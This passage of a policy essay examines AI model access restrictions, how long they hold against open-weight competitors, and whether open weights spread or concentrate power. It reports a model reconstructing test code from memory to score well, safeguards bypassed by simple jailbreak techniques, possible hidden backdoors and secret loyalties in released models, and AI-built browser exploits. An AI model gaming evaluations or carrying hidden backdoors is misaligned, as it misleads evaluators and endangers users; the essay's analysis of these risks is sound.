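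People also oppose restrictions for non-commercial reasons. *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), an essay from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, accepts that temporarily restricting Mythos may have been right because it was the first model of its kind. But it warns that less friendly companies could use the precedent to control who gets AI and what answers it gives them. It also argues that restrictions divert money and attention from resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harmful uses of AI. Mythos can find software flaws very quickly, but people still have to repair them and were already struggling with the number of reports. Meanwhile, the Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from the federal cybersecurity agency's 2027 budget.

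The budget cut is a serious problem, but the essay doesn't show that access restrictions caused it. The government could both restrict a model and fund the agency properly, and Project Glasswing used a restriction to give defenders time for repairs. The argument is stronger where officials' attention is limited, because those who spend June negotiating over one jailbreak have less time to help hospitals install updates.

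### Why the warnings might be honest

Amodei says he supports restrictions because models like Mythos could do great damage to banks, infrastructure and national security in the wrong hands. He counts AI companies among the actors who might seize power, and his proposed law would let the government block a model only for a short list of tested dangers. He has not asked for one laboratory to control AI, so if Altman's remark about a single laboratory was aimed at Anthropic, it misdescribes the company's public position.

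Anthropic's caution has also hurt its business. It kept Mythos Preview off the open market and runs costly safeguards, and the government blacklisted it after it refused the Pentagon's terms. A company that cared only about money would probably have avoided some of this harm.

Costs like these are evidence of sincerity, but investors still valued Anthropic at close to a trillion dollars, and a reputation for caution may attract customers. The 18 days without Fable are not evidence of sincerity, because the government imposed them.

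Similar warnings have come from people who don't sell AI models, including experts who worked on the international AI safety report. In September Huo spoke to researchers who thought that the leading companies were racing to build more capable systems while safety fell behind. Academics can gain attention or grants by warning of danger, but they don't gain customers when a competing model becomes unavailable. Their warnings are strong evidence against the idea that companies invented the danger, but they don't support letting companies manage it alone. Many of these researchers criticize the companies harshly.

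Even a company with a selfish motive may be telling the truth. A locksmith who says your lock is weak would like to sell you a new one, and the lock may still be weak. The motive only makes the warning less informative, and a simple calculation shows by how much. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that a new model is dangerous. An honest company would warn you about 90% of dangerous models and, by mistake, about 10% of safe ones. After it warns you, the chance that the model is dangerous is:

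**(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 90%**

If the company profits from fear and also warns you about 60% of safe models, the same calculation gives a 60% chance that the model is dangerous. If it warned you about 90% of safe models, the chance would return to 50%, and you would have learned nothing from the warning. These numbers are invented, but with any numbers, a company that warns too readily can make its warnings worthless without making them evidence of safety. To learn more, you need someone else to test the model.

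### Altman's own interests

The same reasoning applies to people who say that wide access is safe. OpenAI sells access to AI, so it earns more if governments err toward liberty. Wheatley adds that OpenAI's most powerful models are entirely closed, although the company released two open-weight models in 2025. Altman's position, that everyone should use AI and no single laboratory should decide, suits OpenAI's business very well, and the company has no monopoly to give up.

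OpenAI also restricts access to its own models when it thinks they are dangerous, as it did with GPT-5.4-Cyber and Astra. If these limits are sensible precautions, Anthropic's similar ones probably are too.

Altman's language has also moved closer to the language he criticized. Shortly before Astra's release, he told Axios (2026) that the next generation of models would be "sobering for everybody" and said to "take our word for it" that "much, much, much more capable models" were coming soon. Two weeks later, he said that the world is right to be afraid (Constantin, 2026). A critic could call this fear-based marketing. A kinder explanation is that he had seen what the new models could do, but Anthropic could have said the same about Mythos in April. *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (Axios, 2026) reports that even in September, he was still connecting "doomerism"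 with a wish for more power and control.

After the US government blacklisted Anthropic, OpenAI agreed to let the Pentagon use its technology for "all lawful purposes". Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee, dismissed the deal's apparent extra restrictions as "window dressing". Fortune (2026) reports that Altman told users of X the deal was "definitely rushed", but said he had wanted to calm the dispute between Anthropic and the military. That may be true, but OpenAI worries about concentrated power and still supplied the world's most powerful government after Anthropic had refused that government's terms.

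None of this refutes Altman's argument, just as Anthropic's interests don't refute its warnings, but it does mean that neither company can judge the other neutrally. Scott (2026) takes a harsher view in *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, arguing that the industry's "open" and "safe" camps are heading toward the same future.

### Four tests for a pretext

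Outsiders can't read an executive's mind, but they can check whether a restriction does what its stated purpose requires. Four questions are especially useful.

If a limit is based on a measured danger, the company should be able to point to a test result, and models that test as more dangerous should face stricter limits. If two models score the same and only one is limited, something other than the measured danger explains the difference.

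**Does the restriction bind the company itself?** If an ability is too dangerous for customers, the company should at least record and limit how its own staff use it. Some internal use is unavoidable because somebody has to test the model.

**Does the limit block competitors more than attackers?** If a criminal can avoid a limit by switching to another model, but the limit still stops a rival's engineers, it protects the company better than the public.

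**Does the limit end when the danger does?** The company should say in advance what would lead it to lift the limit, such as a repair or a better safeguard, and lift it once that happens.

Anthropic held back Mythos Preview and limited Fable's help with building frontier AI within about two months of each other, so the two restrictions make a good comparison.

| Test | Holding back Mythos Preview | Limiting Fable's help with frontier AI |
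|---|---|---|
| Tracks a measured danger | Yes | Weakly |
| Binds Anthropic | Not in the same way | No |
| Blocks competitors more than attackers | No | Yes |
| Ends when the danger does | Partly | No stated end |

There is fairly good evidence that Anthropic did not use safety as a pretext for limiting access to Mythos Preview. The company could point to flaws that the model had found, and it gave access to Google and Microsoft, which compete with it in AI. This doesn't fully prove that Anthropic was fair, since Google is also an investor in Anthropic and OpenAI was not among the named partners. But a company that mainly wanted to hold back its rivals would be very unlikely to start by giving Google its best model.

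The results are worse on the other two tests. Anthropic's researchers kept using Mythos Preview, for example in their work on encryption. Anthropic named a condition for wider release and partly acted on it in June, but gave no clear timeline for releasing the hacking abilities. That could be justified, since many of the flaws may still need repairs, but outsiders can't tell when that reason will no longer apply.

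The limit on building frontier AI does much worse. Anthropic was unsure how severe the risk was. Much of the evidence that its models can speed up AI research comes from its own laboratory, yet the limit applies to everyone except Anthropic. It directly affects university researchers and rival companies, while someone planning a cyberattack doesn't need to design an AI chip. Anthropic made the limit visible after a day of protest but didn't say under what conditions it would lift the limit.

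This does not prove that Anthropic was lying. Its leaders may sincerely believe that the world is safer if the most careful company stays ahead, and that theirs is the most careful. Every laboratory could believe that about itself. An honest company with this belief would impose much the same limit as a greedy one, and knowing the company's motive does not help a researcher whose work the limit blocks.

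The tests can also be wrong. A sincere company may fail the first one because a danger is too new to measure, and waiting for a good measurement could be reckless. It could also be passed by a cynical company that chooses a benchmark on which its rivals do badly. Cheating would be easier to spot if companies published their criteria before they knew which models would be affected, and if someone else ran the measurements.

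## How long does a restriction hold?

Anthropic never said when the public would get the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview. Less than six months after it announced the model, another developer had published one that could do much of the same work. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic post, that models of that kind "have now arrived".

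Anthropic could restrict only its own model, so its restriction delayed the spread of a dangerous ability but could not prevent it. The same is true of most restrictions on a single model.

### Ways around a restriction

Rival closed developers tend to catch up first, because they have similar chips, money and staff. In April 2026, two closed models, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that the UK's AI Security Institute had observed, according to its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that by late June, OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber outperformed Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 on key benchmarks. OpenAI also restricts its strongest hacking models, so this did not make the ability available to everyone. But once two companies have an ability,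 it stays restricted only as long as both keep restricting it.

Developers of open-weight models follow the leading developers. US companies accuse Chinese developers of catching up by distilling the answers of US models. In the summer of 2026, US developers tightened their defences against distillation, and for more than two months Chinese developers released only smaller, cheaper models. The commentator 佘 (2026) writes in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that some people took this as proof that Chinese models had depended on distillation all along. In October the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which 佘 considers a clear counterexample. The defences evidently did not stop progress, but they may have slowed it, since nobody knows when the model would have come out without them.

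Someone who stole a closed model's weights could use the model without waiting for other developers to catch up. Restrictions can also fail in a more ordinary way, through resold accounts. Someone who passes an identity check can sell access to someone who would fail it, and the developer can close the account only after noticing the resale.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues that strict limits push people toward unsupervised channels. Between October 2024 and May 2025, one network smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips before US authorities broke it up. In one survey, 69% of organizations suspected or had evidence that employees were using banned AI tools. These examples show that people can get around restrictions, but not that restrictions fail, because even more chips might have gone abroad without the export controls. The paper is more convincing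 about supervision, since a developer that turns people away can no longer see what they do.

### Measuring the lag

In early December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The AI researcher Raschka (2026) calculated this in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, using an index that puts models from different years on one scale. For each open-weight model, Raschka measured the time from the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high to the day the open-weight model's weights became public.

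Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4. The model scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. No better open-weight model had appeared by December 3, so open models were by then 93 days out of date. The 64-day lag is more useful for judging a restriction, because it measures how long only closed models had that level of ability.

The lag at release varies a lot. It was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025, 95 for Kimi K3 in mid-2026 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo in December 2026.

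The research group Epoch AI found a longer lag for hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. The scores came from Epoch AI's Cyber ECI, a cybersecurity version of the index it uses to compare models' general ability.

Two government bodies had tested the previous model, GLM-5.2. AISI gave it 70 short hacking tasks, on which it did about as well as closed models released four months before it. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, it got about as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), rated the model equal to a closed model from December 2025 in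 general ability and one from February 2026 in hacking.

| Measured by | Open-weight model | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | About 3 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

### Why the figures differ

The three-month and six-to-seven-month figures concern different models, so they don't establish that hacking ability spreads more slowly than general ability. CAISI's results suggest the opposite. Epoch AI published its estimate before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were available. Kimi may be better at hacking than GLM-5.3, in which case the lag in cybersecurity has since shrunk.

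The measured lag also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train a model for a public test, deliberately or not, and the model may then do worse on real tasks that only roughly resemble the test.

A related problem is that models may remember the code they are tested on. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a test in which the security company Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source code. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had reconstructed the original code from memory, which can reveal what the testers changed. Irregular had seen closed models do this too, so it does not necessarily make the lag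 look shorter, but it does make the scores a poor guide to what a model could do with unfamiliar software.

Long attacks are harder than short tasks because one failed step can stop everything after it. GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 multistage attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Closed models had begun the same progression with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, about eight months before GLM-5.3.

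None of these lags includes the time a company spends with a model before selling it. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a company uses a model internally for two months before releasing it, and an open-weight model matches it three months after that release, outsiders with the open model are five months behind the company's staff. The three-month lag is usually the relevant one for misuse, since criminals rarely have access to internal models, but for concentration of power the relevant lag is the full five months, or longer if the company never releases its best model.

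### The case of Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, Chmura (2026), in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, reports. Adding Epoch AI's lag gives a simple forecast of when an open-weight model would match it:

**April 7 + 6 to 7 months = October 7 to November 7**

The nearest match, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, came sooner. Z.ai announced it on August 14 but held back the weights for two weeks, until about 143 days after Anthropic's announcement, when anyone could download them. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built working exploits, programs that take advantage of a security flaw, in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). A difference of six in 410 could easily be due to chance.

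| Event | Days after April 7 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic sells Fable 5 to the public, with hacking blocked | 63 |
| Z.ai releases GLM-5.2 | 70 |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber is ahead of Mythos 5 on key benchmarks | 77 or fewer |
| Z.ai publishes GLM-5.3's weights | About 143 |
| Forecast from Epoch AI's lag | 183 to 214 |

It is harder to say when a closed model that anyone could buy matched Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 is one candidate, but AISI doesn't say the two were equal. Fable 5 is another, but its safeguards block hacking. An open-weight model may therefore have been the first to give the general public this hacking ability without effective safeguards.

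The forecast was probably too late because it averaged several kinds of hacking, while the comparison with Mythos Preview covers only one. Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find security flaws, and SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that it did worse than Western models on other security tests. The abilities that made Mythos Preview dangerous did not all spread at once. According to SecureWorld's *Alert*, GLM-5.2 had matched Mythos at finding bugs two months before GLM-5.3 came close at exploiting them. The restriction may have lasted longest for multi-step attacks.

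Anthropic has an interest in describing a free competitor as dangerous, but other evidence supports its main finding. Fasano and colleagues note that CAISI also judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity. They found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards.

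In June, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued that it was already too late to keep such abilities from attackers. The Stimson Center expected an open version of Mythos within a year and concluded that restrictions work only in the very short term. Both were right that open models would catch up, and this happened sooner than the Stimson Center expected. But "moot" is too strong, because the delay lasted almost five months, and Anthropic says defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in that time.

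### Black October

Less than two months after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, people began to speak of a "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert attributes the name to a surge of newly disclosed security flaws, including one in the programming platform GitLab. AI's cyber risks seemed to be starting to materialize. At the end of the month, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals over a suspected theft of billions. Lambert considers the cryptocurrency industry a poor guide to new harm because it has a very long history of hacks.

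Closed models also improved that autumn, and attackers can use either resold accounts or downloaded weights, so the timing is not enough to blame open-weight models. A count of flaws or the size of a theft can't establish which tools people used either. If most attackers buy access to closed models, better checks on accounts would prevent more attacks than keeping a model like GLM-5.3 private.

The lack of a proven link doesn't prove that open models weren't involved either. Blanco reports that by October 6 nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, and Lambert thought at the time that this weakened the case for banning open models. However, an attacker who runs a downloaded model leaves no record with its developer, so investigators would often struggle to identify the model. By the end of the month Lambert was asking whether he had misjudged the danger, though he saw the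 strain on security emergency responders as a sign that the system was working. More disclosures can mean defenders are finding flaws before criminals do, so the number of disclosures can't show whether defenders or attackers are ahead.

### What a delay is worth

A delay protects a computer only if its owner installs a patch before attackers can exploit the flaw. Suppose a defender with early access to a model finds a flaw on day 20, and the software company releases a patch on day 80. A bank installs it on day 90 and a small hospital on day 200. Attackers get an equally capable model on day 143, after the bank has installed the patch but before the hospital has.

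The bank is never exposed, and the hospital is exposed for 57 days. If the developer had released the model to everyone on day 0 and attackers had also found the flaw on day 20, the bank would have been exposed for 70 days and the hospital for 180. The restriction reduced exposure by 70 days for the bank and 123 for the hospital. Extending it by another 30 days would help the hospital but not the bank, while all the model's other users would wait 30 days longer.

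Software companies often publish the code for a security fix before users receive it, which can show attackers where the flaw is. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could use this delay to attack the Firefox browser. The model had up to 48 hours per version and only the information that was public when that version came out. It broke into all six versions released between September 17 and October 26, at a computing cost of about $1,000 each. A user only had to open a web page for the attacker to read files on their computer.

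The total cost was much higher, because the researchers spent more than $100,000 on preparation and testing. Their attacks on the most recent versions also relied on a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla, Firefox's developer, has since repaired. The researchers spent a similar amount on attacking Google Chrome, but those attacks failed. So a published repair doesn't always lead to a successful attack, but a company that takes weeks to deliver the repair now runs a greater risk. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping repairs private until they are ready to ship, and shipping them faster. Firefox and Chrome already release updates every week, but GLM-5.3's fastest attack took 12 hours.

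The number of flaws defenders find is therefore a poor measure of what a restriction achieved. A better measure would include when a defender found each flaw, when the repair became public, when most users had installed it and when the first attack came. Anthropic's partners and the software companies know many of the early dates, and update records could supply the installation dates. Researchers could estimate the effect of early access by comparing these flaws with equally serious ones that people found without the restricted model.

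Developers would also need to know how attackers got their AI. Police and security agencies could record, where possible, whether an attacker used downloaded weights, an ordinary account or a resold one. Testers could run the same hacking tests on every major model, including unreleased ones, and publish the date each reached a given level. Developers could then estimate how long a restriction is likely to last before imposing it, and plan repairs to fit within that time.

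## Do open-weight models spread power?

Once Z.ai had published the weights of GLM-5.3, no company or government could decide who used them. This makes it harder to keep strong models away from hackers. But supporters of open-weight models see it as a major benefit, because anyone with a copy of a model can use it without a supplier's permission.

Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that 25 companies and other organizations signed in July, argues that open-weight models spread power. A start-up or university can run such a model without paying to train one, inspect and adapt it, keep control of its own data, and avoid being locked in to one supplier. Many companies can offer the same model, so they have to compete with one another, and developers of closed models have to compete with all of them. The signatories expect this to keep the gains of AI "broadly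 shared rather than concentrated in a few hands". They concede that the original developer cannot control published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace.

The US export order in June gave supporters of open-weight models a good example. Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable 5 within hours, while a company running its own copy of a Chinese model could carry on as before.

### Running, adapting and inspecting a model

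Many people who are allowed to run a large open-weight model can't afford to. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to the investor Tunguz. At one byte per weight, just loading it takes 35 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which would cost $875,000 at $25,000 each. Storing each weight in half a byte lowers the minimum to 18. Few newspapers or charities could buy that many, so they would have to rent chips, pay a company that hosts K3, or use a smaller and weaker model.

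Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled K3 because it didn't have enough computing power to meet demand. Once Moonshot published the weights on July 27, companies with spare chips could serve those customers. Control over K3 therefore spread mainly to companies with datacenters. This is still much better for customers than relying on one company, since anyone who has a dispute with one host can switch to another running the same model.

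These datacenters are concentrated in a few countries. Gomes cites research that found public cloud regions, the clusters of datacenters that cloud companies rent out, in only 39 countries. Of these countries, 30 had regions with the chips that AI needs. China and the United States together had 49 of the regions with these chips, and the rest of the world had 52. But running a model of a given ability is quickly getting cheaper. The cost of matching GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold in less than two years.

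Companies and programmers adapt open-weight models, often with good results. In *Two Loops*, Luong (2026) counted more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen on Hugging Face. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its model Composer 2 on a version of Kimi. According to Semafor's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*, Anysphere said Composer 2 could match top models from OpenAI and Anthropic at a fraction of the cost. So a small company can own a competitive product without training a large model from scratch.

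Open weights allow only partial inspection of a model. Researchers with the weights can run any test and measure what happens inside the model, which customers of a closed model can't do. But the weights don't reveal what data the developer trained the model on. The computer scientist James Landay told Stanford HAI, a university AI institute, that open weights let people run a model but aren't enough for them to judge whether they can trust it. For that, he wants developers to release fully open-source models.

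In a passage that Willison quoted in 2025, Nathan Lambert argued that without a model's training data, nobody can conclusively rule out that the model adds backdoors, or hidden ways in, to the code it writes. A developer could therefore keep some influence over people who run its model on their own machines. A secret loyalty of the kind the Forethought report describes could also remain in a downloaded model.

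### The next model

A developer can't take back a model that people have downloaded, but it can stop publishing new ones. Moonshot and Alibaba have no duty to keep giving away their best models, and the Chinese government might stop them. In July, Shen (2026) reported in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* that policy analysts thought tighter Chinese rules might be imminent. The Jamestown Foundation, a US research institute, also saw signs that Beijing would regulate open-weight models in tiers.

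Publishing a model's weights gives many people power over that model. If developers stopped releasing weights, everyone could keep using the models they had, but those models would gradually become outdated. Control over the most advanced models stays with the few organizations that have the chips, staff and money to train the next model, and they can use that model internally before anyone else sees it.

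Published models help other developers catch up. Luong argues that sharing models and methods has helped Chinese laboratories stay close to the frontier with far fewer chips than their American rivals. This adds competitors, which makes it harder for one company to dominate. However, the newcomers are well-funded laboratories, so ordinary users gain a wider choice of suppliers but no control over what those suppliers build next.

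Competition also limits what closed developers can charge. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, called Qwen "fast and cheap". Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) says that OpenAI and Anthropic may struggle to justify high prices if businesses can do most of their work with cheaper models they control. Customers can also refuse unwelcome terms, such as Anthropic's rule on keeping Fable users' data.

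Open-weight models limit closed developers' power most for routine tasks. A company that needs a model to answer customers' emails has plenty of alternatives, but one that needs the best model in the world for AI research has very few, so its supplier can demand much more. Open weights therefore do least to limit the power that closed developers get from the most advanced abilities, which are also the most useful to someone trying to seize power.

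OpenAI's releases are good evidence that competition can make developers more open. In August 2025 it published gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models in almost six years. The Decoder reports that Stanford researchers saw this as a direct response to Chinese competition, which had probably made developers more willing to accept the risks of publishing weights. But OpenAI chose which models to release and kept its most powerful ones closed.

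### The Open-Weight Paradox

Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, published *The Open-Weight Paradox* in April 2026. He argues that limiting open-weight models could make AI less safe unless people get a supervised alternative, such as subsidized access to a monitored cloud service. Without one, he expects limits to lead to more unsupervised use, deeper dependence on foreign cloud companies, and a move to suppliers not bound by Western rules.

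Gomes has the most data on unsupervised use, but it is indirect. He cites chip smuggling and a survey on banned AI tools, neither of which involved a restriction on open-weight models. When an employee uses a banned chatbot at work, the chatbot's operator can still monitor the conversation.

The figures on cloud regions show that many countries already depend on foreign computers, and Gomes infers that restricting open-weight models would make them more dependent. Suppose a health ministry in a country without AI chips wants to summarize patient records. It could run a small open-weight model on its ordinary servers. Without one, it would have to send the records to a foreign company or not use AI. This reasoning is sound, but it is a prediction about what ministries would do, and some would choose not to use AI.

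The third claim is also a prediction. Gomes points to DeepSeek R1, which a Chinese company developed despite US limits on chip exports. R1 shows that customers had an alternative, but not how many would switch. Later evidence from American companies supports his prediction better. Several chose Chinese models for their price and quality, although they still had access to American ones. Customers who switch this readily for a lower price would probably also switch if they lost access.

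Gomes writes that open-weight models can reduce inequality between countries, but that this benefit is inseparable from the danger that people will remove the models' safeguards. His preferred solution depends on controls built into chips.

### The July letter

The release of Kimi K3 turned this into a political dispute in the United States. The Jamestown Foundation reports that the model ranked first on one leaderboard for coding the parts of websites that users see. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, was surprised that Beijing still allowed the release of such a capable open-weight model. According to Krywko, he also warned that such models could lead to "full AI communism" if they came to dominate.

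Some US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones, although the government had no detailed safety standards for American models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Critics, including the Trump adviser David Sacks, feared regulatory capture, in which safety rules end up protecting the largest companies from competition. An OpenAI spokesperson said that China's progress was "not an argument against openness" but showed that the country needed a national framework for testing models.

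On July 24 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared the industry letter in his first post on X, according to Fortune (2026). Its first signatories included Meta, Microsoft, Hugging Face, Palantir and the French developer Mistral. Google and OpenAI joined over the weekend, and by early August the letter had 235 signatories (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026). Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory to decline to sign (Axios, *Anthropic's lonely island*, 2026).

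Amodei explained why in a statement for Anthropic, writing that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities were "a public good". He argued that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would protect US developers from competition but would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate businesses. He agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition for at least some uses.

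Amodei disagrees with the signatories about safety. They say that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and that openness lets more people find and fix problems. He thinks broad access is at least as likely to favor attackers as defenders, especially in biology. He wants mandatory safety tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He also wants tighter limits on chip sales to China and measures against large-scale distillation.

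Neither side wants to ban open-weight models as a category, so the two are closer than the absence of Anthropic's signature suggests. But they disagree about the strongest models. If a test has consequences, some models will fail it, and a release is harder to justify when the developer can't withdraw the model afterward. The tests could therefore keep some of the most capable open-weight models off the market, and those models would do the most to reduce closed developers' lead. The signatories warn against "premature restrictions", so the dispute is largely about who decides when a restriction is premature and on what evidence.

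The Next Web accuses Anthropic of inconsistency. When the government withdrew Fable in June, Anthropic complained that other models offered the same capability, so the restriction took it only from people who followed the rules. The signatories made much the same argument about open-weight models in July. The argument is fair against a ban, which Amodei also opposes, but less persuasive against testing, because a new model might have an ability that no existing model offers.

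The law firm Mishcon de Reya objects to Amodei's focus on China. It argues that because Anthropic sells models to the US government, the company's complaint is about powerful AI in the wrong state's hands, which may be good US policy but "is not a safety argument". Amodei's argument does address concentration of power, but it offers people outside the United States little protection from American power.

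Business interests explain much of who signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out that Nvidia benefits from every model that creates demand for its chips, while Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to models that only they can offer. OpenAI signed anyway, perhaps because it also has open-weight models, or because refusing would have looked bad. Microsoft's copy also lists the food delivery company DoorDash, which later turned out to have an obvious interest in the outcome.

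### American dependence on Chinese models

In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. They examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

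The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compares these models with network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. American phone companies bought it because it was cheap and worked well, despite early security warnings, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it and similar equipment. The chairs think AI models could be even harder to remove, because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. They found the United States has no open-weight alternative that competes on both price and performance.

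The chairs see a deliberate Chinese strategy in which developers lose money on cheap models with the state's support, other countries come to rely on those models, and the terms then change. Some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models.

Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) explains that Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on a provider's computers in the United States, including an assistant that handles about 80,000 interactions with guests and hosts a day. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer. Airbnb's dependence on Alibaba is limited, because if Alibaba stopped publishing weights, the assistant would still work. Airbnb would have time to find a replacement, unlike Fable's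 customers in June.

Beijing could still gain influence in other ways. In a letter at the start of the investigation, the House Select Committee on China cited federal tests in which leading Chinese models repeated the Communist Party's approved narratives far more often than comparable American models did. This could matter a great deal when students use a model to learn history, though it probably matters little when a model is rebooking a holiday. Companies would also rely on China for better models unless someone else offered good ones.

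American researchers have a similar problem. Heath listed "China is winning" among the themes of Open Frontier, the San Francisco meeting that Andy Konwinski's institute organized in June. Konwinski told the researchers there that the frontier "will not close on its own", but through a series of decisions by people like them. Many scientists can't do their work through a chatbot, because they need to change a model or look inside it. *The Use of Open Models in Research*, from the Georgetown University centre CSET, found that open models can support important research that closed ones can't. American organizations helped produce 64% of the papers in its sample.

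Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on technology, told Axios he was "very worried" about losing access to Chinese models. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, the computer scientist Yoav Artzi calls open models a lifeline for academic research, including his own. If access ended, researchers could keep studying the models they had already downloaded. But someone who studies how the latest AI systems deceive people would soon be working on models that few people still used, and might miss new kinds of deception.

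The obvious remedy is better American open-weight models. In September, Congress was considering a bill to promote their use and publicize the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026). The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) also questions whether US strategy does enough to spare companies a choice between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones. A ban on Chinese models without good alternatives would push many users back to a few closed American developers. That would reduce Beijing's influence but give more power to the companies that worry Konwinski and Sacks.

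### What if an autocrat downloads the weights?

Anyone can use published weights, including a ruler who wants to silence everyone else. Publishing them therefore limits the concentration of power only if it helps most people more than it helps a powerful few.

The Chinese government doesn't need open weights, since it can get models from companies under its control. Amodei writes that the most dangerous model may be one that a country trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services. He says this danger doesn't depend on whether developers publish their weights.

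Open weights matter more to rulers who would otherwise have to rent AI from abroad. A foreign supplier can cut off their access, as Microsoft did with an Israeli military unit, but no supplier can cut off a ruler who has his own copy of K3 and enough chips to run it. Open weights protect Airbnb in the same way.

A government has more resources than its opponents for using an open-weight model. Suppose the government has 10,000 AI chips and the opposition can rent ten. Both have the same weights, but the government can do a thousand times as much work. It also has phone records, cameras and police. Only the government would have enough computing power to read every message in a large city.

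Some ways of resisting a government need little computing power. An opposition party might need only a few chips to check a budget for missing money, and a journalist could use a small model to search leaked contracts. This helps the public if newspapers can publish the findings and courts can act on them. If the ruler controls the press and the courts, the journalist might be arrested and nothing else might change.

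The effect also depends on who would have strong AI if nobody published weights.

| Who would have strong AI without open weights? | Likely effect of publishing weights |
|---|---|
| The ruler only | Citizens, courts and journalists get a tool they lacked |
| The ruler and the public, through hosted services | Suppliers can no longer cut off either side |
| Nobody in the country | The ruler gains most, because he has more chips, data and police |

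In a democracy with a powerful government and a few leading AI companies, the first row is the main worry, and open weights are a useful protection. They let a legislature or a newspaper use a strong model without needing permission from the people it is investigating. The protection weakens if open models fall too far behind, since a model six months out of date may be much weaker than the newest systems once AI research speeds up. In a poor dictatorship, the third row may be more realistic, and releasing the same weights could help the ruler tighten his control.

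Releasing an open-weight model can also concentrate power indirectly. The House chairs describe attacks on several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in the autumn of 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Enough attacks like these could persuade frightened voters to accept sweeping government control over AI. Releasing an ability that mainly helps attackers may therefore leave people less free to use AI than a narrow restriction would have.

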